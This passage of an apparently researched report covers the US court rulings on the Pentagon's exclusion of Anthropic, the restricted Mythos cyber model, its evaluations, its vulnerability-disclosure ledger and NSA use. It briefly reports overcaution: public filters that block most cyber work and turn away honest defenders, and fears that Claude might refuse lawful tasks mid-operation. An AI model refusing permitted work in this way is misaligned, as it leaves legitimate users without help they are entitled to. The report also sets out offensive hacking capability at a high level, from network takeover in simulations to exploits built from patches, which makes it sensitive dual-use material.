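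Judge Lin also found that the government had violated Anthropic's Fifth Amendment right to due process. Anthropic had lost its right to compete for federal work, and the supply chain risk label had damaged its reputation. More than a hundred business customers told the company they were worried about being associated with it. The government should therefore have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond first, except in an emergency, and she found no emergency. Notice would also have helped the Pentagon, because Anthropic could easily have explained that it had no way to switch Claude off.

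Michael had written that Anthropic's terms gave it an "operational veto" and so met the definition in section 3252. Judge Lin held that Congress was concerned with covert acts, such as hiding malicious code in a product, and that openly insisting on a contract term is very different. The government then argued that a supplier this hostile might turn to sabotage if it did not get its way. Lin found no evidence of this and reasoned that, under the government's argument, any technology supplier could become an adversary of the United States by asking probing questions or bargaining stubbornly.

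Hegseth had also failed to make the required finding about less intrusive measures. He stated in standard wording that none was available and sent six identical notices to congressional committees, without discussing any alternative. The Pentagon could have used ordinary procurement to stop buying Claude, with Anthropic's help. The department's rules also require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while negotiating the contract with Anthropic.

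Judge Lin concluded that the official reasons appeared to be a pretext. She pointed to the rushed paperwork, the government's changing explanations and its interest in Mythos. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April and gave government partners access to it. On 17 April, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on it. News outlets reported around that time that the White House budget office was preparing for agencies to use Mythos, and that the NSA and NASA had begun deploying it. The government offered no evidence to explain why it would work with a company it considered an intolerable security risk.

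The Mythos talks are good evidence that the government did not really fear sabotage, although they began a month after the designation. An agency that suspected Anthropic of poisoning its models would be foolish to let one search government software for flaws. The talks are weaker evidence that the government did not fear Claude might refuse a task in combat. An agency could sensibly use Anthropic's models to examine code and still keep them away from weapons, because if a model refuses to examine a piece of code, the agency loses some time and can try another tool.

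Judge Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, because the company's arguments on that point were too thin. The government did not try to defend Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic, and conceded that no statute authorised it.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Judge Gregory Katsas of the D.C. Circuit, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the section 4713 exclusion on 25 September. The majority focused on whether the Pentagon could rely on Claude to follow instructions, and drew much of its evidence from Anthropic's own account of how it trains the model.

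Anthropic has trained Claude to refuse certain tasks outright, such as making biological weapons. It also trains Claude to follow a constitution, a written set of general principles such as balancing helpfulness against harm and respecting privacy and political freedom. Testers can check forbidden tasks one by one, but it is much harder to predict how a model will apply general principles in unforeseen situations, which are common in combat. Katsas found Claude's past refusals and the dispute over the overseas operation reason enough for concern.

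He had made a similar point at the hearing in May. "It might not work in ways the government wants it to work," he said, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. He added that the model was "still unpredictable", and Rao called it "a fundamental black box".

This reasoning is strongest for future models. The Pentagon has to replace its models every few months to keep up, and each new one comes with whatever values and refusals Anthropic chose to train into it. The department depends on the company to disclose what the department's own tests might miss. Michael had told Judge Lin that Anthropic's behaviour had destroyed the trust this requires, but she saw no basis for suspecting sabotage. The D.C. Circuit majority was more willing to leave the judgement to Hegseth, and treated balancing the risks of a new technology as part of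 his job.

The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term it considered essential, not for supporting stricter regulation of AI. On due process, it found that the Pentagon had notified the company promptly and given it a fair chance to contest the decision. Section 4713 allows notice to be delayed for an urgent national security interest, which Hegseth had invoked. Anthropic had pointed out in March that the Pentagon was also requiring it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months. A department may need time to replace a product it urgently wants to remove, but six months is long enough to hear the supplier's side first.

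In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its interpretation. He argues that Congress's own words show it had different threats in mind.

### The dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the May hearing she had called the Pentagon's action "spectacular overreach", as Whitford reported in *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’* (2026). According to a summary of the D.C. Circuit case by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, an online archive of court cases, she argued that Anthropic "did fall within" the definition of a supply chain risk. The summary almost certainly omits a "not" by mistake, because that was the majority's view.

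If so, Henderson agreed with Judge Lin that Anthropic was not a supply chain risk, and she applied the broader of the two definitions. Since Anthropic is clearly a "person", she must have disagreed with the majority about which acts the statute covers or whether the evidence showed any risk that Anthropic would commit them.

### What remains in force

Judge Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's business outside the Pentagon. It sets aside the section 3252 designation and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings, and stops the agencies that acted on Trump's order from enforcing it. An agency can still drop Claude for ordinary reasons such as price or performance. A defence contractor can buy from Anthropic and use Claude in its commercial work. Judge Lin refused the government's request to delay her injunction for seven days, because the government had obeyed the March injunction for five months without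 reporting any harm.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems and out of contractors' work for the department. An aircraft maker, for example, could use Claude to check the software in its airliners but not in a fighter it builds for the Air Force. The panel delayed the formal effect of its decision, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The delay probably made little practical difference, because the court had never suspended the exclusion.

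It is less clear how far the Pentagon has gone in removing Claude. According to the Clearinghouse's summary, the department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and began taking the model off its systems. But the government argued before Judge Lin that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts.

On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, either by the same three judges or by the full D.C. Circuit. The company argues that the majority gave the secretary of war "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required, and that the decision conflicts with Judge Lin's and with precedent.

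The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November, when Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) cites three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and full-court rehearings are rare. If the court takes the case, it will normally cancel the panel's judgment, but the exclusion will continue unless the judges suspend it.

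The government's appeal against the March injunction in California was still on hold in August. Both sides had asked the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, to wait for the D.C. Circuit's decision. A final judgment usually makes an appeal over a temporary injunction moot. To restore the wider measures, the government would therefore have to challenge the August ruling.

### Whether the rulings conflict

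The two outcomes are legally compatible because Anthropic can fail to qualify as an adversary under one statute and still present a risk under another that covers any person. Judge Lin was also reviewing a much broader set of measures, including a government-wide ban and a boycott by private companies. The D.C. Circuit was considering only what the Pentagon may keep out of its own systems, which is where the Pentagon's case is strongest.

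But the courts do disagree about the facts they both considered. Hegseth signed both determinations on the same day, and both relied on Michael's memorandum. Judge Lin read it as evidence of retaliation for public criticism, while the D.C. Circuit majority accepted that the Pentagon was responding to a refused contract term. They also differ on the overseas operation, where Judge Lin saw only a question from one executive and the majority saw a dispute over whether the contract allowed that use.

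The two rulings are also hard to reconcile on procedure. Judge Lin relied on the D.C. Circuit's August decision about Hesai, a company that the government had labelled a Chinese military company. The court held that the government had to give notice and a chance to respond before applying such a label, unless it could show a particular need for urgency. A month later, the D.C. Circuit panel in Anthropic's case accepted notice given after the decision. Section 4713 explicitly allows this in urgent cases, which may explain the difference, but it leaves Anthropic without the right to be heard first that Hesai had. That may be Anthropic's best argument for a rehearing.

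### What this means for suppliers of security tools

Suppose a company sells the government a tool that finds software flaws and writes exploits to confirm them. The contract forbids using the tool to break into Americans' devices without a warrant, and the AI model that runs the tool refuses some requests that look like attacks.

Under Judge Lin's reasoning, the company is safe from a supply chain designation as long as it is open about its limits. An agency that dislikes those limits can buy another tool. Under the D.C. Circuit's reasoning, the same limits could justify an exclusion, even if the company has done nothing hostile, as long as the agency reasonably fears that the tool will refuse a task when it is needed. The tool's trained refusals may put the company at greater risk of exclusion than the contract clause does, since a clause cannot stop a program from running. But a disagreement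 about what the clause means could also count against the company.

The D.C. Circuit's view matters more to most suppliers than Judge Lin's. Only the D.C. Circuit can review exclusions under section 4713, so its reading applies nationwide, while other courts do not have to follow Judge Lin's reading of section 3252. Civilian agencies can also use section 4713, as well as the Pentagon. An agency that wants to exclude a difficult supplier will naturally choose the statute with the broader definition.

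The effects also reach companies that have no dispute with the government. Trade associations told Judge Lin that their members did not know what to do about products that already contained work done with Anthropic's help, and that some would have to redesign what they sell to the Pentagon. One of those groups, the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), has since published *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), which criticises the September decision for widening the range of conduct that counts as a risk and leaving contractors uncertain. CCIA's members sell to the government, so they have an interest in a narrow rule, but the uncertainty is real because the majority did not require bad intent and almost any security product has some function that its maker restricts.

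Most of the outside groups that filed briefs in the D.C. Circuit supported Anthropic, including former military leaders, 149 former judges, civil liberties groups and employees of OpenAI and Google. Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute, was the only filer to back the government. He agrees with Judge Lin that officials cannot end judicial review by invoking national security, and that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objects to a supplier staying in a critical system while keeping control over the system's lawful uses.

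A security company can address that objection without giving up its limits. It can tell the agency before the sale which requests the model refuses, let the agency test those refusals on its own systems, and agree in writing on exceptions for emergencies. It can also help the agency keep a second tool ready. These steps would not have satisfied Hegseth, who wanted no limits beyond the law, but they would make it harder for an agency to argue that it could not know how the product would behave.

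## Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos

On 7 April 2026, twelve days after Judge Lin first blocked the government's measures, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to sell to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the model as better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company attributes this to the model's general skill at writing and reasoning about code. If that is right, any developer that builds a good enough coding model will give it similar cyber abilities, whether or not it intends to.

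Anthropic expected this to happen soon, and feared that some of the developers would be less careful about who used their models. It therefore gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders first, so they could fix flaws before attackers had an equally good tool. It hoped to release models of this class widely once it had filters that could detect and block their most dangerous output. It planned to try new filters on a less capable Opus model before relying on them for Mythos.

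### Who got Mythos, and on what terms

The launch partners were the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the hardware makers Apple, NVIDIA, Broadcom and Cisco, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Members could search their own code and open-source code for flaws, test finished programs without seeing the source code, and simulate attacks on their own systems.

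Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. After that, members would pay $25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens. They could use the model through Anthropic or through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. Members agreed to share what they learned where they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations, 4% of the maximum it offered in credits, although the volunteers who maintain open-source software would have to deal with many of the model's results.

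In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the original 50 or so in Project Glasswing. According to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the newcomers were based in more than 15 countries and included suppliers of power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. Each newcomer had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Glasswing then had about 200 members, but Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools.

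On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing into a larger scheme, which Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) divides into three tiers. 정 (2026), in *앤트로픽, AI 보안검증 확대⋯전력망·금융망까지*, described them for the Korean outlet iNews24:

- Defensive access is for public bodies, companies and universities that monitor networks or analyse flaws.
- Red-team access also allows simulated break-ins, but restricts work that could cause large-scale damage.
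- Specialised access is for a few organisations that test the protections of critical systems such as power grids, flight operations, interbank transfers and government networks.

Glasswing members moved to specialised access automatically, while Anthropic and the US government jointly check new applicants. All three tiers include Mythos 5.1, a successor to the Preview, which only about 50 organisations had in April. A hospital's security team can apply for Mythos 5.1, but would face tighter limits on what the model may do than a power company testing its own grid.

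### Mythos and the public Fable models

Anthropic sells another line of models, Claude Fable, to the general public. The two lines have matching version numbers, such as Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and the US government ordered access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 suspended together. This suggests that the lines are closely related, and they may be the same model with different safeguards.

For a security team, the important difference is what the filters block. Anthropic says Fable 5.1 and its other public models "block most cyber work". This also stops many honest users, and the company is still trying to reduce how often the filters block programmers who only want to write secure code. Users who pass the checks get looser filters.

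The public can still get some defensive help from Anthropic's models. In June the company was selling Claude Security, a product that used its public models to scan a customer's code and suggest patches. A company can let a model do more in a product like this than in an open conversation, because the company designs the task and controls the output.

### What the tests measured

Anthropic's own evidence in April consisted mainly of flaws. Over a few weeks, Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company described three cases that maintainers had already patched:

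- A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it.
- A 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to process video, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it.
- Several flaws in the Linux kernel, which the model combined by itself, let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine.

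For many of the unpatched flaws, Anthropic published a hash, a short code computed from the details of the finding. The hash reveals nothing about the flaw, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can check that they match the hash. This makes it hard for the company to invent findings later, though a match does not show that a finding is serious or even correct.

Later disclosures include some serious flaws. Anthropic lists one in wolfSSL, an encryption library, that let an attacker forge security certificates for any host. Another let outsiders get administrator rights in the messaging program Rocket.Chat.

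The UK government's AI Security Institute tested the model independently. Its first tests used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a target system and retrieve hidden text. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a success rate of 73% on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

These challenges test skills one at a time, whereas a real intrusion may need dozens of steps across several machines. The institute had therefore built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The attack on it has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and the institute estimated that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the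 next best model. The institute limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, and the model was still improving as it approached that limit, so a higher limit would probably have raised its score.

The simulation was easier to attack than a well-run network. It had no defenders watching, it lacked common security tools, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The testers also gave the model access to the network and told it to attack. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once inside, but could not say how the model would do against strong defences. Ransomware gangs could find many weakly defended systems, but the result is much weaker evidence about whether the model could get into a well-guarded military network.

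In April the model also failed Cooling Tower, a simulation involving the computers that control industrial machinery. It got stuck in the office part of the network, so the test showed little about its skill with industrial equipment. A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six, according to Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

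In November 2025, the institute also estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was every 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both substantially exceeded the faster estimate. The institute did not know whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

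These results are now old, as are the models tested. The best models are also close to the maximum score on some of the tests. On CyberGym, an academic test of finding flaws, language models' scores rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The institute had already said in April that it would need simulations with active defenders to tell the strongest models apart. The spring scores are best read as a minimum for what Mythos 5.1 can do.

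### Whether other models find the same flaws

If other models can find the same flaws, withholding Mythos protects little and mainly inconveniences defenders. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, has argued since the launch that Anthropic overstated how special its model was. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) accepts that AI is good at finding flaws but says this ability extends well beyond any single model. VulnCheck had found in June that some fixes in Anthropic's records predated Anthropic's reports of the flaws. One fixed a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that AISLE, another company using AI to look for flaws, had found first.

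Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) says that a flaw one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another, and that the company is seeing more such rediscoveries. Anthropic therefore shortened the time maintainers get before it publishes a flaw. It will also ask an outside coordinator for help if maintainers haven't replied after 15 days, instead of 30, and publish full technical details 30 days after a patch, instead of 45.

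The first of two replies to the objection is that finding a flaw is only the start of an attack. Mythos Preview stood out most in the UK institute's long simulation, where it had to combine many steps. A weaker model might recognise the OpenBSD mistake when shown the relevant lines, yet be unable to find them in a whole operating system or exploit the mistake.

The other reply is that Anthropic never expected to keep its lead. In June it predicted that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without safeguards. On this view, the overlap in models' capabilities is a reason to patch vulnerabilities quickly. But the argument gets weaker every month, because once attackers can get an equally capable model elsewhere, restricting Mythos holds back only the people who would have used it for defence.

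### How many flaws have been fixed

Anthropic keeps a public ledger of findings in open-source software that it has reported or plans to report. Each entry begins as a hash. Anthropic adds the severity ratings once it has told the maintainer, and names the project when the disclosure period ends. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported VulnCheck's count of the entries as of 2 November.

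| Status in the ledger | Entries |
|---|---|
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Reported to the maintainer, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicate | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Total | 7,349 |

Maintainers had thus received 5,083 reports that were still valid, and the ledger listed 4.3% of them as fixed. Poireault says that less than 0.5% of all 37,966 of Anthropic's candidate flaws had been fixed. The correct figure is 0.57%, but it is a poor measure because nobody had told the maintainers about most of the candidates.

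The 4.3% figure is too low. Anthropic's dashboard counted 629 patched flaws on the same date, or 12.4% of those reported. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the dashboard includes every reported flaw for which the maintainer has since released a fix, even if the maintainer never answered Anthropic. Only 217 of the 629 had the status "fixed" in the ledger.

The ledger also seems to lag behind. VulnCheck criticised Anthropic for adding only 15 fixes between VulnCheck's September and November reviews. But the dashboard's count of patched flaws, which VulnCheck had noted as 421 in September, rose by 208 over roughly the same period. The figure of 208 is probably closer to the true number of new fixes.

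VulnCheck also mistakenly read the sharp rise in duplicates as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first. Anthropic defines a duplicate in the ledger as a flaw that its own models found twice. The duplicates reflect sloppy bookkeeping, which wasted the time of maintainers who received the same report more than once.

Patching has progressed, but more slowly than discovery. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew that 97 of them, about 6%, had been patched. By November the patched share had doubled, but the number of reported flaws still waiting for a patch had grown from about 1,500 to almost 4,500.

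The ledger leaves out what Glasswing members find in their own products, which may be most of the programme's results. Anthropic told the press that the programme had found more than 129,000 flaws between April and July, 33,000 of them high-risk. Outsiders cannot check these figures or see how many of the flaws members have fixed. Some indirect evidence comes from Anthropic's report in May that a Palo Alto Networks release had contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster than before. Both companies were probably using other tools too, so Mythos may explain only part of these changes.

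The number of fixes also does not measure how much safer anyone is, because users may not have installed the patches and a trivial flaw counts as much as a dangerous one. The severity ratings are doubtful too. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% of them that severe.

VulnCheck found 442 publicly catalogued flaws that it could credit to Anthropic, about 0.5% of all flaws published in 2026, and attackers had used only two of them. Garrity takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But the low number used is equally consistent with a successful programme, because attackers are likely to make little use of flaws that defenders find and patch first.

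His complaint about the burden on maintainers is stronger. The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received 45 reports from Anthropic in the autumn. By early November they had published 34 of these and assessed 25 of the published reports. They said 19 were not vulnerabilities and rated the other six as low severity. This confirmation rate is far below the 94.2% from outside firms, but the two are hard to compare because Anthropic's scanning service can send findings to projects without human review, and curl is so heavily examined that few serious flaws may remain. Checking the reports still took curl's developers time and uncovered nothing urgent.

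In October Anthropic (2026) conceded that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. It began offering free scans to open-source projects that ask for them, and started a separate programme that sends models, engineers and threat research to the defenders of critical infrastructure. The engineers may matter more than the models, because the shortage is of people who can check a finding, write a safe patch and get it installed.

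### Unauthorised access to Mythos

The press also reported in 2026 that people had gained unauthorised access to Mythos. Restricting a model to selected customers protects it only as well as those customers, their contractors and Anthropic guard their accounts. About 200 organisations had joined Glasswing by June, and a large one may give many employees access. Each new member helps defence but adds logins that an attacker could steal.

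Anthropic can close a stolen account once someone notices the theft, but it cannot stop a thief who has the model's weights. Logins are much easier to steal than weights, and a vetted user's login is especially attractive because Anthropic has loosened the filters on that account.

Restricting access to Mythos can keep the number of attackers who have it small and make it harder for them to work at scale unnoticed. An agency would still be unwise to assume that no adversary has used Mythos just because Anthropic has not sold it to one.

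### The November pause on general release

Anthropic went further on 30 November, when Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. It had also delayed training its next model, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei presented the company's measures as voluntary first steps towards rules he wants Congress to make law.

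In April Anthropic held back one model, Mythos, because of what it could do to software. The pause applies to every new frontier model, and to misuse in general. It also suggests that Anthropic has not solved the problem it described in June. Anthropic said then that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough to release Mythos-level abilities to everyone. Fable's filters avoid part of the problem by blocking most cyber work, but they also turn away many defenders.

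The pause covers only general release, so vetted customers may still get new models. Members of the verification programme are promised access to future models as well as current ones. While the pause lasts, vetting may be the only way for a security team to use Anthropic's newest model, which makes the choice of whom to admit more important. Anthropic also forgoes sales to unvetted customers. The pause gives defenders extra time only if other developers do not release something equally capable. In June, Anthropic forecast that many of them would be able to release such a model between December 2026 and June 2027.

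## The NSA's use of Mythos

The NSA was using Mythos Preview within two weeks of its announcement, while the Pentagon, the agency's parent department, was arguing in two courts that Anthropic endangered military systems. Most of what the public knows about this comes from unnamed officials who spoke to newspapers.

### From the first report to the engineers inside the agency

Axios' *Scoop* reported on 19 April that the NSA was using Mythos, citing two unnamed sources. One of them said other parts of the Pentagon were using it too. It was unclear how the NSA was using the model, though most other organisations with access were scanning their own systems for flaws. Anthropic and the Pentagon declined to comment, and the NSA did not respond. Reuters could not immediately verify the story, according to Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist,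 Axios reports* (2026).

Officials soon told Bloomberg that the NSA was using Mythos to search Microsoft software for flaws and comparing the model with its other tools (Curry, 2026, *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws*). The model's speed and efficiency reportedly impressed the agency. The officials did not say which flaws Mythos had found, or whether the NSA already knew of them. Because the NSA spies on foreign computers, it may well keep some Windows flaws secret. If Mythos found one of those, the NSA would learn that anyone with a similar model might soon find it too.

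In May, a New York Times story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer as *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026) reported that Susie Wiles, the president's chief of staff, had authorised the NSA to keep using an advanced Anthropic model despite the Pentagon's designation. Officials said the reason was a shortage of chips. The newest versions of ChatGPT needed Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, and the classified cloud networks had too few of them, while Mythos could also run on the previous generation. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon also did not cover the NSA.

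The same officials said that Anthropic and the government were finalising a classified contract for the NSA. The contract left out the phrase "any lawful use" and barred the model's use on Americans' data. The White House wanted other companies to sign similar terms. It was therefore willing to accept a limit for the NSA much like one Hegseth had punished Anthropic for demanding. Intelligence officials did not mind, because the law already restricts what the NSA may collect on Americans. The limit could still matter, since the NSA has acknowledged buying records of Americans' internet traffic, the kind of legal purchase that worried Amodei.

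In early June the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the arrangement, reported that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA to help it use Mythos for offensive operations (Paganini, 2026, *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos*). The sources expected the model to be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China or Iran. Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* adds that the engineers were helping customise the model for "specialized applications". The sources did not know whether the engineers assisted with live operations or only with the set-up.

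The New York Times published the fullest account in August, which The Philadelphia Inquirer carried as *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026). Officials said the NSA had permission to use Mythos on an "experimental" basis. The agency was using it to test the US military's network defences and look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. Current and former officials also described tests of the model's potential to hack into highly protected foreign networks. A senior official who had recently left government said giving up Mythos would have been "unilateral disarmament".

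Several news organisations with their own sources have reported that the NSA uses Mythos, and it would be surprising if they were all wrong. Two newspapers have reported that the NSA uses it for offensive work. Neither established that the NSA has used Mythos to break into a foreign network, and it is possible to look for weaknesses in a network without breaking into it.

Offensive use would also weaken the Pentagon's case in court more than defensive use does. The D.C. Circuit accepted that the military could not be sure Claude would follow instructions. A refusal matters little when the NSA is examining code, but a refusal halfway through an intrusion could expose the whole operation. An agency that planned to rely on Mythos for such work would have to believe that it is dependable or that Anthropic's engineers could make it so. The Pentagon could answer that it has to experiment with Mythos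 to find out whether it is dependable.

### The test on classified systems

On 11 June, Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a Senate hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Winnipeg Free Press) notes that Warner attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and Cyber Command. The remark spread widely after The Economist quoted it.

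An unnamed official gave the Associated Press a milder account on 23 June. The official said that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested Mythos on highly sensitive government systems and that the model had identified certain flaws, some within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*. The Economist's defence editor also posted that an official had told him Warner misunderstood Rudd, as Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reported. On that account, the work was red-teaming, in which authorised testers attack a system to find its weaknesses before a real attacker does. Both journalists may have spoken to the same official, so their accounts may not be independent. The NSA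 declined to comment.

If the model finds that a server on a classified network runs an old file-sharing program with a memory flaw, it has identified a vulnerability. To exploit it, the model must write code that works against that exact version, gets past the server's protections and takes control. To break into the whole system, it must then find passwords or further flaws and move from the server to the machines that hold the secrets. Any of these steps can fail, and many flaws that are identified are never successfully exploited.

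Anthropic has measured part of this gap. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) describes a test on 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, that had become public in January and February. Mythos worked from the published patches, which show where the mistake was. It crashed the system with 18 of the flaws but produced only eight distinct exploits, so it often triggered a flaw without turning it into a working attack. The first proof of concept took 31 minutes and the slowest exploit about 5.7 hours, which makes Warner's timescale believable.

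His claim about "almost all" classified systems is harder to believe. Mythos Preview often failed to take over the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network, even though it had no active defenders. Breaking into nearly every classified system would be a stronger result, unless those systems were poorly defended or the testers gave the model many attempts and a lot of help.

If Warner was right, the government cannot secure its networks by patching flaws one at a time. A disloyal employee, an infected USB drive or a tampered product could give an attacker a foothold, and the attacker could then use a model like Mythos to take over the network before anyone noticed. Agencies would have to divide their networks into smaller parts, reduce what each account can reach, and watch for intruders who are already inside. But even if Warner was right, the test would not show that a foreign government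 could get in from outside, because authorised testers can start from the inside.

If the official was right, the NSA got a list of weaknesses to repair, which is the purpose of such exercises. How worrying the list is depends on how many flaws it contains and how serious they are. Some may be old flaws with patches that nobody had installed, and finding those would be evidence of poor network maintenance more than of the model's ability.

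The official's account is safer to rely on, but it is not a full denial, because a model that did not exploit a flaw within hours may have done so within days. An official also has reason to play down weaknesses in classified systems, while Warner was repeating a general's words at a banking hearing. Constantin (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* that nobody has claimed a real compromise of any system.

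On 19 June some NSA analysts learned that they would lose access to Mythos 5, because the administration had restricted Anthropic's newest models that month on national security grounds, to keep them from foreigners. Defense One reported that the agency's red teams, which were testing the country's most sensitive networks, lost access because their authority to use Mythos came through Project Glasswing. Other parts of the agency could perhaps still use earlier versions under existing arrangements. The administration lifted the restrictions about two weeks after imposing them.

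### One flaw on both sides

The networks that the NSA protects and the foreign ones it breaks into often run the same software. If Mythos finds a new flaw in Windows, it is probably present on Pentagon laptops, in American hospitals and in a foreign ministry that the NSA wants to spy on. The agency can tell Microsoft, which will patch the flaw for everybody, including the foreign ministry. Or it can keep the flaw secret and use it, which leaves the laptops and hospitals exposed to anyone else who finds it.

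The NSA has disclosed some software flaws and kept others secret. In January 2020 it told Microsoft about a flaw in the way Windows checked security certificates, and let the company credit it publicly. In 2017 the WannaCry ransomware spread through hospitals and businesses around the world, using an exploit that Microsoft said was stolen from the NSA. Microsoft had released a patch two months before the outbreak, but many victims had not installed it.

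Keeping a flaw secret makes most sense when nobody else is likely to find it. Frontier models make it more likely that someone else will, as the growing number of rediscoveries suggests. *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026) warns that faster discovery may leave governments with fewer exploits to use. An agency with Mythos can look for replacements, but each may work only briefly. That gives the agency a reason to use an exploit soon after finding it, when it might once have saved it for a crisis.

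Disclosure has also become riskier. Once Microsoft publishes a patch, an attacker with a model like Mythos can work backwards from it to an exploit before many organisations have installed the patch. The NSA can do the same to foreign targets that are slow to update, so it loses less by disclosing a flaw than it might seem.

The case for keeping a flaw secret also depends on who uses the software. It is weak for an open-source library that runs in American banks and power stations, and stronger for a product that only the Iranian government uses, because a flaw there endangers few Americans and disclosing it would mainly help Iran.

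### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

The US government decides such cases through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which "equities" means the competing interests that agencies have in a flaw. The White House published its charter in November 2017. A flaw enters the process if it is newly discovered and not publicly known. The charter sets out these steps:

1. The agency that has the flaw submits it, with a recommendation to disclose it or keep it.
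2. The process's secretariat, which the NSA runs, tells the other member agencies within one business day.
3. Agencies with an interest in the flaw have five business days to agree or object.
4. If any of them objects, their experts meet within seven business days to look for a compromise.
5. If they find none, the Equities Review Board decides, by majority vote if necessary. An agency that still disagrees can take the case to the National Security Council.

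The board includes the intelligence agencies and the Pentagon, but also departments with more interest in a patch, such as Homeland Security, Treasury, Energy and Commerce. Members consider how widely the affected product is used, how likely an adversary is to find the flaw, how much harm the flaw could do, and how valuable it is for intelligence. They can choose a middle course, such as telling users how to protect themselves without revealing the flaw. If they decide to disclose it, the government aims to tell the maker within seven business days. If they keep it secret, they must review that decision every year.

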